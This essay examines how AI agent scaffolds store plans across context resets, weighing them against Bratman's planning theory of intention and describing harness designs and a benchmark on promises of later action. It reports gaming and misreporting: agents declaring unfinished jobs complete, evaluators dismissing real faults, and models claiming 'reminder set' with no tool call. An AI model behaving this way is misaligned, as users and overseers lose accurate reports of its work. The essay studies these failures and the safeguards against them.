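# Written plans in AI agent scaffolds as substitutes for intention

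## What an intention does, and what a language model lacks between calls

An AI agent that writes code or operates a computer consists of a language model, which chooses the next action, and ordinary software called the scaffold, or harness, which carries it out. The scaffold builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its files. These files often include a written plan, such as a to-do list, a progress file or entries in a task tracker, that records which steps remain. People rely largely on intentions to get through a long task. Philosophers of action use "intention" to mean a settled decision to act that guides later reasoning and conduct and that the person does not lightly reopen. Written plans appear to do for agents what intentions do for people. Whether they do, and which functions of an intention they serve, depends on what intentions do and on what information a language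 model has when it is called again.

Suppose a coding agent is moving a company's software from one testing tool to another and stops in the evening. The next morning, a timer starts the agent in a new session, a run of model calls that shares none of yesterday's text. The scaffold gives the model a file containing the line "step 4 of 7: migrate the tests", and the agent opens the test folder and carries on. Did anything intend step 4 overnight? The agent was idle, but that doesn't settle the question, because a programmer who goes home with the job half done still intends to finish it, even while asleep. People say so because of how the programmer would think and act on waking.

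OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, contains a template for a plan file. A similar one has kept Codex working for more than seven hours on a single prompt. The template requires a progress list with checkboxes, a log that gives the reason for every decision, and enough background for someone to restart the job from the file alone. OpenAI wrote it for "a single, stateless agent" or a human novice. Either would be new to the job and carrying out decisions it had no part in making.

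### What survives a model call

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model call as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a text prompt p into a text answer a. The function f consists of the network's design and its weights, the numbers set by training, and no call changes either. The model also has no variables in which a history could build up. The next answer can depend on the last one only if somebody writes the last one into the next prompt, and p must contain everything that distinguishes one user's conversation from another's.

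Companies that sell access to models build their interfaces around this fact. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so to continue a conversation, a developer sends the whole history again with each request. The developer may also make up earlier replies and send them under the model's name, and these then count as what the model said before.

OpenAI likewise calls each text request independent and stateless, yet it also offers stored conversations that work across sessions and devices, and it describes that interface as stateful. Both descriptions can be true because the model still starts from the text, which OpenAI's servers now store and feed back in. The customer pays again for all the earlier tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text). A developer who doesn't use OpenAI's storage must also send back the reasoning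 that the model wrote before answering, in encrypted form, if later calls are to build on it. Anthropic is testing a similar service, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

The model is therefore "memoryless", in the strict sense that none of its earlier work reaches it, only when the scaffold has dropped the context of earlier calls. Suppose the agent writes at noon that it will migrate the tests once it has repaired the imports. An hour later, in the same session, that sentence is still in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can read in one call, and it can affect what the agent does next. But this text is a fragile record. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, point out that the model has no direct access to its earlier conclusions and must derive them again from the words.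 They also calculate that an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get through thirty steps in about 4 per cent of attempts, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. This figure assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one, whereas coding agents routinely run tests and fix what fails.

Engineers partly control how often that happens. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic's staff said the core difficulty of long jobs is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". By March 2026, Anthropic had reported that its engineers used to clear the context between stretches of work and hand a fresh agent a file with the next steps, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled. This was much less of a problem with Claude Opus 4.5, so they ran the whole build as one session and let the scaffold summarise the older text. Engineers can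 therefore often avoid a break like the one in the example. But the model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next, even when the calls are a second apart in the same session, though more of the text is usually lost overnight than between two such calls.

The scaffold's running program doesn't have to survive between calls either. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of every event outside both the context window and the scaffold. When the scaffold crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. In such a design, only some stored text and the model's weights, which thousands of other customers share, have to persist between calls.

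Future models might retain more in their weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) observe that existing models do not transfer what they pick up in context to their long-term parameters, and propose an offline "sleep" phase that would. Google Research publicised the method in October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as research that has yet to reach a product. The reported evaluations covered translation into languages new to the model, recall over very long texts, the absorption of facts, and mathematics. These all concern knowledge or skill, and would not show whether a decision to migrate the tests persisted through the sleep phase as a decision, or only as the fact that somebody had once planned it.

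### The planning theory of intention

Much research on artificial agents explains that difference using the planning theory that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. The theory separates intending from wanting. A person can reasonably want to spend the evening at a concert and also want to spend it at home, but it would be a mistake to intend both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the contrast to AI agents: desires describe states that an agent may prefer, while intentions commit it to a course of action, so that it need not reconsider all its options at every moment.

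*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) explains, for people who build robots as well as for philosophers, why an agent should bind itself in this way. It proposes that an agent's existing plans should limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. An ideal agent could work out at each instant which available action had the highest expected utility, that is, the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A real agent needs time for the calculation, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make the agent's assumptions false. Designers of AI planning programs in that period mostly avoided the problem by assuming that nothing would change before the program had executed its plan, and decision theorists took the list of options as given.

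Plans shape later reasoning by raising questions about means and by ruling out options. A woman who has decided to read a certain book today must work out whether to get it from the library or a shop, a question she had no reason to consider before she decided. If she intends to pay for the book in cash, she cannot also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. If she has left the method of payment open, she can still spend the cash at lunch and buy the book with a credit card. This flexibility is one reason to keep plans partial. Another is that the details of a distant future are seldom worth settling early.

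An intention controls what a person does when the time comes. Grünbaum's *Memory and Commitment to Do* describes someone who stops for lunch halfway through assembling Ikea furniture, then resumes the work without first reconsidering the reasons for having the furniture. An intention also resists reconsideration in the meantime. Someone who plans to attend a meeting can decline a colleague's suggestion of coffee at the same hour without comparing the two. She can also arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be at the meeting, a further role that Bratman and colleagues mention and then leave aside.

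Each of these roles comes with a norm. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) names three: consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. The 1988 definitions are fairly exact.

- **Consistency:** it should be possible, roughly, for the agent to carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true.
- **Means-end coherence:** as time passes, she must fill in each plan with sub-plans at least as extensive as she believes success requires. She may put this off, but only up to the point at which further delay would endanger the plan.
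- **Stability:** her plans should be relatively resistant to reconsideration and abandonment.

Critics, including the philosopher Niko Kolodny, have asked why anyone should care about these norms for their own sake and have suspected that they demand only mental tidiness. Bratman replies that planning is useful to agents with limited resources. He concedes that this does not fully explain why the norms should bind in a particular case, so he also appeals to self-governance, arguing that an agent who violates them falls short of governing her own life, at a given moment or over time. The argument from usefulness applies to software fairly easily, since an agent that reopened its whole plan at every step would waste calls and finish less. The argument from self-governance applies only if the agent has a self that its plans could help to govern, which a plan file does not establish.

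Plans also can't be completely stable, because they rest on incomplete knowledge. In the 1988 design, a filter discards new options that conflict with existing plans before the agent weighs the rest. The filter has to use little computation or it would save nothing, and the design allows for the possibility that it may sometimes let a conflicting option through or block a harmless one. An override runs alongside the filter and specifies when the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway.

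They try this out on an imaginary robot, Rosie, who repairs computer equipment and has brought a new picture tube for a dead display. When she arrives, she finds that the contrast is off. Her override reopens the plan and she turns the contrast up, so reconsidering was worth the effort. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length and finds repair slightly better, but not by enough to justify the effort of comparing them. In a third, she ignores a spare tube of a different kind. The spare is a little better, but comparing the two would keep her from important work elsewhere, so she is right to ignore it. No setting of the override gets every such case right. An agent that reopened its plans exactly when this would lead to a worthwhile change could skip the deliberation and simply switch. They think the designer should choose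 a good setting, although they allow that an agent might one day adjust its own.

### A record and a commitment

Like Rosie, language-model agents have limited time and computation, and they also have limited context. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe this as the continuity problem, in which the context window is finite and memory between sessions is weak or absent. They add that models often work out a long procedure again when they should execute it consistently. A stored plan therefore saves reasoning, as a person's plan does, and also supplies a decision that the new session would otherwise lack. Zhou and colleagues compare such stores to a shopping list, an example from Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts. The list replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory.

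A shopping list, however, does not commit its reader to buying anything. Grünbaum argues that resuming work on the furniture after lunch likewise takes more than retrieving a representation of the activity, because a person who had only that would still have to decide whether to do it. The commitment itself must have lasted. His example is Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When Shelby reads "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether it expresses an intention of his, one he has already carried out, or an order for somebody else, so he has to consider the matter afresh every time. Grünbaum adds that moving the notes inside Shelby's head would not help if they remained mere statements about the past. On his account, people have a standing commitment that becomes active again at the right moment.

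The Codex template removes much of Shelby's trouble. Its checkboxes show which steps are finished, its log records the reasons, and the file is clearly meant for whoever works on the job next. But a reader who understands a note still has to decide whether to act on it. OpenAI handles this by instructing the agent to proceed to the next milestone without asking the user for next steps.

When the agent complies, each new session may be deciding afresh, quickly and in favour of the plan, as an obliging stranger might. Or the agent may have a standing commitment made up of two parts. Training has given the model a general readiness to follow instructions, but its weights contain nothing about this company's tests. The file specifies the tests but can't produce action by itself. Together, the two might do what a single lasting state does in a person. The agent's conduct is evidence for one description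 or the other. If it reopens the whole question every morning, it is in Shelby's position. If it reliably resumes, and reopens the plan only when something relevant has changed, the comparison with the furniture-builder is harder to dismiss, however one describes the underlying states.

### What to ask of a stored plan, and of whom

The planning theory raises two questions that experiments can address, namely whether anything stores the decision in enough detail to be useful and whether the agent acts on it at the right time. A note to renew a certificate on Friday is useless if nothing starts the agent on Friday. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes an earlier chatbot whose input included the time since the last conversation. The elapsed time affected what the model wrote but could not trigger a call to the model.

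A third question is whether the plan controls what the agent does. With step 4 in its context, the agent should look for ways to migrate the tests and pass over attractive side projects that would get in the way, but it may write an excellent list and then do something else. A fourth question is whether the agent keeps or drops the plan for good reasons. Readiness to persist can conflict with readiness to revise, and *Proactive AI* takes the classical theories, including Cohen and Levesque's formal conditions for dropping a goal, to show that future action needs both. An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, for example by keeping a perfect record of a plan that has no effect on what it does.

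It is also unclear whose commitment the file would express. The model is one candidate. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) adopts Bratman's definition of intention and looks for encodings of sub-goals inside a model's computation while it generates code. Such an encoding could exist during a call but would be gone afterward. The weights held nothing about step 4 overnight, so the next call would have had to rebuild the encoding from the text.

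Another candidate is the whole system of model and files. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a model plus its harness, and they observe that when such an agent "reflects" on its own work, it is debatable which of the two does the reflecting. Lawton and colleagues have built an agent in which the current intention is a stored record, containing a goal in plain language and a condition that software can check, such as a final answer being known. The record shows where one might look for an intention, though the name alone does not make it one. Zhou and colleagues borrow from the philosophical tradition that lets a mind extend into its tools, but they decline its stronger claims about what a mind is. The tradition's best-known case is Otto, a man who relies on a notebook as others rely on memory. On this view, whatever intended step 4 overnight was spread across a disk, a set of weights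 and the timer that would bring them together.

The remaining candidates are the people behind the agent. Engineers wrote the scaffold and the instruction to proceed without asking, much as Rosie's designer set her override. Somebody at the company wanted the tests migrated and told the agent to do it. That person also went home in the evening and, even while asleep, still intended that the tests be migrated.

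## How scaffolds store a plan and return it to the model

The coding agent could resume step 4 in the morning only because software had kept a line of text overnight and then added it to the model's context. A model can save or open a file only by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the context. Keeping a plan therefore takes several handovers between model and code, and any of them can fail.

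### From tool call to reminder

The cycle starts when the model writes a list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had two sets of tools for this. With the older TodoWrite tool, each call rewrites the entire list, so the model has to restate every item to change one, according to Anthropic's *Todo Lists*. The newer Task tools add or change single items, and an item can carry a description, an owner and links to the tasks that must come first. With either set, the model decides how many steps the job has, what they are and what order to take them in. The code only makes small corrections. For example, if the model writes "task_id" where the tool expects "taskId", Claude Code corrects the name before it runs the call, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

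Only the scaffold's code saves the plan. Pydantic's *Planning* documents a module that developers can add to their agents. By default, the module keeps the plan in the program's memory, and the plan disappears when the run ends. To keep it longer, a developer must connect a database. The module also works with software that restarts crashed programs. After a restart, the module reuses the recorded result of each write instead of repeating the write, so the recovered run doesn't add the same step twice.

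The scaffold then has to return the plan to the context. Pydantic's tools reply to every change with the complete plan as a checklist, which puts the newest version near the end of the context. They do this because updating the plan in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the front of every request, is expensive. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, but only if the beginning of the request stays the same, so each edit to a plan at the front makes the provider process the whole conversation again at full price. The model can also request the list with a tool call.

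Sometimes the model's context lacks the current plan, and nothing prompts the model to retrieve it. Before every request, Pydantic's code therefore compares the stored plan with the latest version in the context, and adds the stored plan only if the two differ. They differ when the scaffold has cut older text to save space, when a run starts with an empty history, or when another program has changed the plan. If the database doesn't respond, the run stops with an error by default, whereas a person who forgets what she was about to do often carries on with something else. A developer can set the module to use the last known copy of the plan instead of stopping.

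A reminder may help even while the original list is still in the context. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information from the context as its token count grows. The company observes this in every model, though the decline is gentler in some. A list from the start of a long session may therefore have little influence on the next action, and a fresh copy may restore some of that influence, an effect researchers have measured.

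Pydantic also labels the text that its code inserts with a note that the agent, not the user, wrote the plan, and that the plan is a record of progress rather than a set of instructions. The code disables any markup inside the steps so that the model can't mistake a step for a message from the system. The label gives the plan less authority than an order, since an agent may normally revise its own plan without asking anyone.

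Finally, the model acts and updates the list. In Claude Code, it moves a task from "pending" to "in progress" and then to "completed", or deletes it. Pydantic instructs the model to keep exactly one step in progress. If the developer turns on dependencies, the code blocks a step until the steps it depends on are completed or cancelled, and it rejects circular dependencies. These tools do not check the work, so a step counts as completed once the model marks it that way.

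Two different models can also divide the cycle between them. In Pydantic's example, a larger model investigates a problem and writes a plan, and a smaller model carries it out, starting with an empty history and receiving only a short prompt and the plan. This matters to the suggestion that a file and a set of weights might together amount to one standing commitment, because the weights change halfway through and only the plan carries over. The smaller model seems more to be carrying out a colleague's written order than resuming something it had decided to do.

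### A task file across a context reset

An invented example shows what gets through. Suppose the agent has spent the afternoon on step 4, and the scaffold is about to clear the context. These are the last lines in it:

```
31 of 48 test files now run under the new tool.
refunds_test fails: expected 10.00, got 10.01.
Rounding each line item fixed it but broke invoice_test. Undone.
Next: check the exchange rates before moving any more files.
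```

The model calls the tool that updates the plan, and the scaffold saves this file:

```
Goal: move the billing tests to the new testing tool
1. install the new tool        completed
2. convert the settings file   completed
3. repair the imports          completed
4. migrate the tests           in progress
   31 of 48 files moved. refunds_test is one cent off: check exchange rates.
5. remove the old tool         pending
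6. update the build server     pending
7. run the whole suite         pending
```

In the morning, the scaffold starts a new session. Apart from its general instructions and the descriptions of its tools, the model receives exactly this:

```
This plan comes from an earlier session. The agent wrote it, not the user.

Goal: move the billing tests to the new testing tool
1. install the new tool        completed
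2. convert the settings file   completed
3. repair the imports          completed
4. migrate the tests           in progress
   31 of 48 files moved. refunds_test is one cent off: check exchange rates.
5. remove the old tool         pending
6. update the build server     pending
7. run the whole suite         pending

Continue with the step in progress.
```

The file preserves the goal, the order of the steps and the agent's place in them word for word, but it doesn't mention the failed attempt at rounding. The new session may well try rounding again, since it is the obvious fix, and break invoice_test a second time. The file also omits the decision to check the exchange rates before moving more files, so the agent might move the other seventeen first. A programmer coming back to her desk would probably remember both the failed attempt and the decision.

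One more line in the file would have prevented this, but the model had to foresee that a reader without its memories would need it. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, recommends a timestamped work log that records what the agent tried, which fix it applied and whether the fix worked. A scaffold can also keep everything, as Anthropic's hosted service does in an event log, and let the model fetch any stretch of it, such as the events just before a certain action. Anthropic's reason is that it is hard to tell in advance which tokens a later step will need. With such a log, the new session could find out about the rounding if something prompted it to look. The model would still need the plan, because the log records what has happened and leaves the model to work out what should happen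 next.

When the agent has moved the last seventeen files and the tests pass, the model makes another tool call, and the scaffold changes line 4 from "in progress" to "completed". The next session starts from line 5.

### Where scaffolds keep plans

The file in the example could be any of several kinds of store, which differ mainly in who may change their contents and what causes the model to see those contents again.

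| Store | Who writes it | Who can edit it | What triggers re-reading | What survives a context reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task list within a session | The model, by tool call | The model; in Pydantic's module, other software too | The reply to each change, a request by the model, or a check by the code | The list, if the scaffold keeps it outside the context |
| Progress file and feature list | The first session, then each later one | Each later session, within limits that its instructions set | The opening routine of each session | The files and the history of the code |
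| General memory file | Agents and developers | Anyone with write permission | A lookup by the agent | All the files, along with earlier versions |
| Shared task list of a team | Mainly the lead agent | The lead, its teammates and the code | A teammate finishing a task | The list on disk |

The list within a session has changed most. In earlier versions of Claude Code, according to the training site Panaversity, the plan existed only in the context, so clearing the context erased it. The Task tools moved the plan to disk. But Anthropic now supplies these tools by default only with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models keep track of multi-step jobs without a written list, so for them the list is mainly useful to people. Anthropic advises developers to turn the tools on only if their own software reads the list, for example to show a user the agent's progress.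 This change doesn't show that the newer models could manage without a stored plan after a reset, because within a session they still have the rest of the session's text to work from.

A general memory file holds facts and lessons as well as plans. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share. A company might give its agents one read-only store and, for each user, a second store they can also write to. A log shows the agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore earlier versions. They can therefore undo an agent's decision by changing the record of it, whereas nobody can undo a colleague's decision that way. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that agents review their recent work and pick out memories worth storing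 for future tasks. This mostly preserves lessons, such as a mistake that keeps recurring. A memory that step 4 of a plan was under way would help only if the agent looked it up and took it as a reason to continue.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen may depend on their notes more than coding agents do. A coding agent that has lost its plan can check the repository to see which tests it has already moved, but a game screen shows where a character is and seldom why the player went there. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's engineering posts, describes a version of Claude that played Pokémon and kept notes outside its context over thousands of game steps. According to the summary, Claude tracked information across context resets, including its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies.

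These designs differ in how much of the re-reading they leave to the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* argues for leaving more to the model, because instructions that a developer loads in advance don't scale across many tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent when it could filter the output of its own tools. This is evidence that a model can choose well among search results it already has. Remembering to open a plan that isn't in the context is a different ability, and most scaffolds for long jobs use code or a fixed routine to reopen the plan instead of relying on the model to remember.

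### A list of failing features

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described such a routine. Anthropic's engineers had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build entire web applications from short prompts, such as a request for a clone of the company's chat site. The scaffold ran the model in a loop over many context windows and summarised older text as each one filled up. The results fell short of production quality, and the failures followed two patterns. In the first, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then had to guess what had been done and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. In the second, which occurred later in a project, a new session found that much of the application already worked and reported that the job was finished.

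The remedy divides the work between an initializer agent and a coding agent, which receive different prompts. The initializer runs once. It creates a progress log and a script that starts the application, and it records the first version of the code in Git, which keeps the history of every change. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. The list for the chat site had more than 200, each with a description, test steps and a field that shows whether it passes. One entry, for the new-chat button, has five steps, including clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

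The initializer marks every feature in the file as failing, so the job is assumed to be incomplete from the start, and an agent has to change the marks one feature at a time. This guards against the second pattern, since a session that finds a half-built application also finds a long list of features that don't work yet.

Each coding session then follows the same routine, as described by Prabaker and Wilson. The agent finds its working directory and reads the progress record. It runs the start-up script and a quick test to check that the application works before changing anything. It picks one failing feature, builds it, and tries it out in an automated browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code to Git and marks the feature as passing. If any features remain, the scaffold starts another session with an empty context. The rule of one feature per session is meant to stop the agent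 from attempting everything at once. The browser test addresses another failure the speakers describe, in which a button looks finished but has no working code behind it.

The engineers also had to protect the list from the agents that used it. They chose JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, which looks more like ordinary notes. According to Seven Mental's summary of the design, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, coding agents may change only the field that shows whether a feature passes. In the planning theory, a plan is stable because the person who holds it is disposed not to reopen it, whereas this list relies on a file format and an instruction, neither of which prevents an agent from rewriting the file.

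The list was also too detailed in some cases. Wilson said that the initializer could write down hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Bratman and colleagues advised agents to keep their plans partial to avoid this risk. Another weakness of the design is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

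Anthropic's next design, from 2026, addresses both problems. A planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. Its instructions are to be ambitious about scope but avoid technical detail, since an early technical mistake would spread into everything built on it. A generator writes the code one feature at a time, in stretches of work called sprints. A separate evaluator judges the result.

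Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to check it, and the evaluator objects to whatever seems wrong or too vague. They exchange files until they agree on a contract. The contract for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. This process comes fairly close to meeting Bratman's norm of means-end coherence, because the agents fill in each part of the plan when they need it and leave the rest open. The scaffold also inserts the original specification into both agents' sessions at regular intervals, so that they keep the whole product in view while negotiating a part of it.

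The evaluator is a computer-use agent that opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and compares what happens with the contract. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults. Early versions would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work. An engineer had to read the logs and rewrite the prompt several times before the judgments looked reasonable. He still found this easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

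To test the design, the engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full scaffold. The single agent's version looked plausible, but its game didn't respond to the keyboard. The scaffold's planner expanded the request into sixteen features over ten sprints, and its game could be played, although the engineer soon got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The full run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than twenty times as much as the single agent. It is hard to tell whether the stored specification and contracts improved the game, because the scaffold also had a dedicated critic and used far more computation.

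### Context anxiety

Some of this machinery compensated for Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic's engineers called this tendency "context anxiety". Summarising the older text did not fix it, because the same session continued with a shorter history and the tendency could persist. Clearing the context and giving a new agent a handover file did fix it, but this made the scaffold more complicated, used more tokens and added delays.

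An agent may wrap up early even with a good list of unfinished tasks in front of it, so the habit was not a failure of memory. Switching to a new agent fixed the problem because the new agent had plenty of room left in its context window. The handover file gave it the plan.

When the same scaffold ran Claude Opus 4.5, the resets became what Anthropic called "dead weight", and the team removed them. In the talk, Prabaker said instead that Opus 4.5 had the anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's engineers wrote in two accounts that it ended with Opus 4.5, which is probably right. Either way, a new model made part of the scaffold unnecessary within months.

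With Opus 4.6, the team removed more of the scaffold. They took out one component at a time because an earlier attempt to simplify it all at once had failed to match the original's results. The sprints proved unnecessary, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. Without the planner, however, it started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. In this case, the model could manage the order of its own work but still benefited from a written statement of what to build. The engineers judged this from a small number of builds. They also decided what to remove, which matters to the question of whose commitment a plan expresses.

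The evaluator was also still useful for tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic tested the simpler scaffold on a request for a music production program, which took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for it, and that the record button didn't capture sound. Continuous sessions didn't make the files redundant either. Prabaker and Wilson warn that automatic summaries lose detail and can drift from the original, so a long session still needs explicit criteria and a shared record outside the conversation.

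Other scaffolds make the agent continue when it tries to stop early. In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley introduced the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which feeds the same prompt to a coding agent repeatedly. A Claude Code plugin based on it intercepts any attempt to stop and sends the agent back to work until it meets a stated completion condition or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The code therefore provides the persistence, even if the model tries to stop every round.

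### Many agents and one list

When several agents work on the same job, the stored plan also has to prevent them from duplicating or undoing each other's work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent creates tasks and its teammates carry them out, each in its own context window. A teammate that finishes a task takes the next free task that has no owner.

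The code enforces more for a team than for a single agent. It locks a file while an agent claims a task, so that two agents can't take the same one. It keeps a task closed until those it depends on are complete, then opens it automatically. Developers can add checks that stop an agent from marking a task as completed, or that keep an agent working when it is about to go idle. A teammate that starts in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead's review. Agents without the Task tools, which by default include those running on newer models, coordinate by sending messages instead.

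The number of handovers grows quickly in such projects. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions to write a 100,000-line compiler, so each agent started afresh about 125 times on average. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by November 2026 one model had coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

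The fullest account of how dozens of agents share a plan comes from a mathematics project. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University, which keeps a graph of all the project's theorems and how they depend on one another. Agents used the graph to decide what to try next. The graph probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement, since the platform also made Lean run faster and let agents search for results to reuse.

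Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the unit of work on the platform is a "card", which holds the statement of one theorem and, later, its accepted proof. Before anyone worked on a card, other agents usually checked that the statement was true, and they caught several false ones early. A completed card is better evidence that the work was done properly than a ticked item on a to-do list, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, while an agent can tick off a task it has done badly.

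The agents also kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take. On the fifth morning, the estimate for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur was still one to three weeks. By mid-afternoon it was down to between a few days and a week, and the agents finished the last part at about 9:40 that evening. Minutes later, three of them saw the new status on the platform within twenty-five seconds of one another, and two described it in their reasoning as the milestone they had been working toward that day or evening.

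## Remembering to act later

Suppose step 5 of the migration plan, removing the old testing tool, has to wait until the payments team confirms that it no longer needs the tool. A file can store the step and its condition indefinitely. But if the team's email arrives on Thursday evening, when no session is running, nothing in the file will prompt the agent to act on it. For that, the agent would need what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out a postponed action when its time or cue comes. People can fail at this even when they have stored the intention well. For example, a woman might remember every detail of her plan to phone her mother at six, but not think of it until midnight.

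### What reminders do for people

Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, cite diary studies in which forgetting to act later made up 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory failures. They review "intention offloading", which means creating a cue in the environment, such as a phone alert or a parcel by the front door, to trigger a delayed intention.

In one laboratory task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag certain circles to a different edge. They can rely on memory, or they can move those circles toward that edge in advance, so the position serves as a reminder. In one experiment, people forgot about 45 per cent of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5 per cent when they used reminders. The delays last only seconds, but performance on the task weakly predicts whether people remember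 to visit a web page days later.

Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, tested a longer delay. They asked 152 students to send an email two days later at 7 p.m. Of those who had to rely on memory, 37 per cent sent it on time, compared with 84 per cent of those who set an alarm or similar reminder and 92 per cent of those who scheduled the email in advance. The difference between the two aids could be due to chance. An alarm only signals when to act, so the student still has to recall what it was for and send the email. Scheduling also automates the sending, so the student no longer has to intend anything at 7 p.m.

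A to-do list in a drawer records what to do, but it doesn't remind anyone what to do or when to do it. Gilbert and colleagues report evidence that reminding people when to act may help more than reminding them what the action is.

Reminders also have drawbacks. They take time and effort to set, and in experiments where people earn points, they tend to set more reminders than would maximise their score. People are also more likely to set reminders for valuable intentions than for trivial ones, so if the phone holding the reminders dies, they may remember only the trivial ones.

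Even with a good reminder, people seem to keep part of the intention in their heads. Gilbert and colleagues review a brain-imaging study in which setting a reminder reduced the change in activity in a region that represents the content of an intention, but not in a region they associate with being ready to act. They conclude that people hand over the details to the reminder but still have to remember that something needs doing. A language model retains neither between calls, so the scaffold has to supply both the details and the cue that something needs doing.

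### Promises with nothing behind them

People decide whether to set a reminder partly by how much they trust their own memory. A more basic question for a chatbot is whether it will run again at all. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers almost never tell models whether they will, and studies what models promise as a result.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remind her to pay the rent tomorrow morning. If the agent has no scheduler and replies that it will remind her, the promise is *empty*, because nothing in its tools or runtime can carry it out. If it has a scheduler, the promise is *anchored* when the model calls the scheduler in the same turn and *unanchored* when it doesn't. A reply such as "Done, reminder set" with no call is a false action claim. The test for anchoring requires only a call to a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong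 day would pass.

The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery of a document, and memory across conversations. The researchers tested each model on these requests in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only tools that can't affect the future, such as a calculator. Each of the other three added a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass work to human staff.

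Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Most of the failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4 per cent, mostly because it told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, and the human annotators who checked its labels saw only replies from the open-weight models.

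The 45.9 per cent is uncertain too. The judge labelled some replies as empty promises that the annotators read as refusals or questions. If the judge was wrong in every such case, the rate is still at least 31.5 per cent. The rate also depends on which requests were used. The researchers searched two public chat logs and found no usable examples of people asking a chatbot to act later, so they wrote just over half of the requests from templates. The small models failed on about half of the template requests and about a quarter of those taken from real voice-assistant commands.

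A scheduler brought the small models' failure rate down to 14.8 per cent, but they failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so for 1.2 per cent of such promises, with a margin of error that reaches zero, and one of the small models, Gemma 4 12B, made the call every time. Counting replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time, would raise the small models' figure from 7.6 to 16.4 per cent.

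Tang and colleagues told the small models in plain words when they run. This cut the models' failures to 25.0 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. The researchers also had the models rewrite any reply that the checker flagged, which dealt with unanchored promises by removing them. None of the fixes they tried made the models call the scheduler more reliably.

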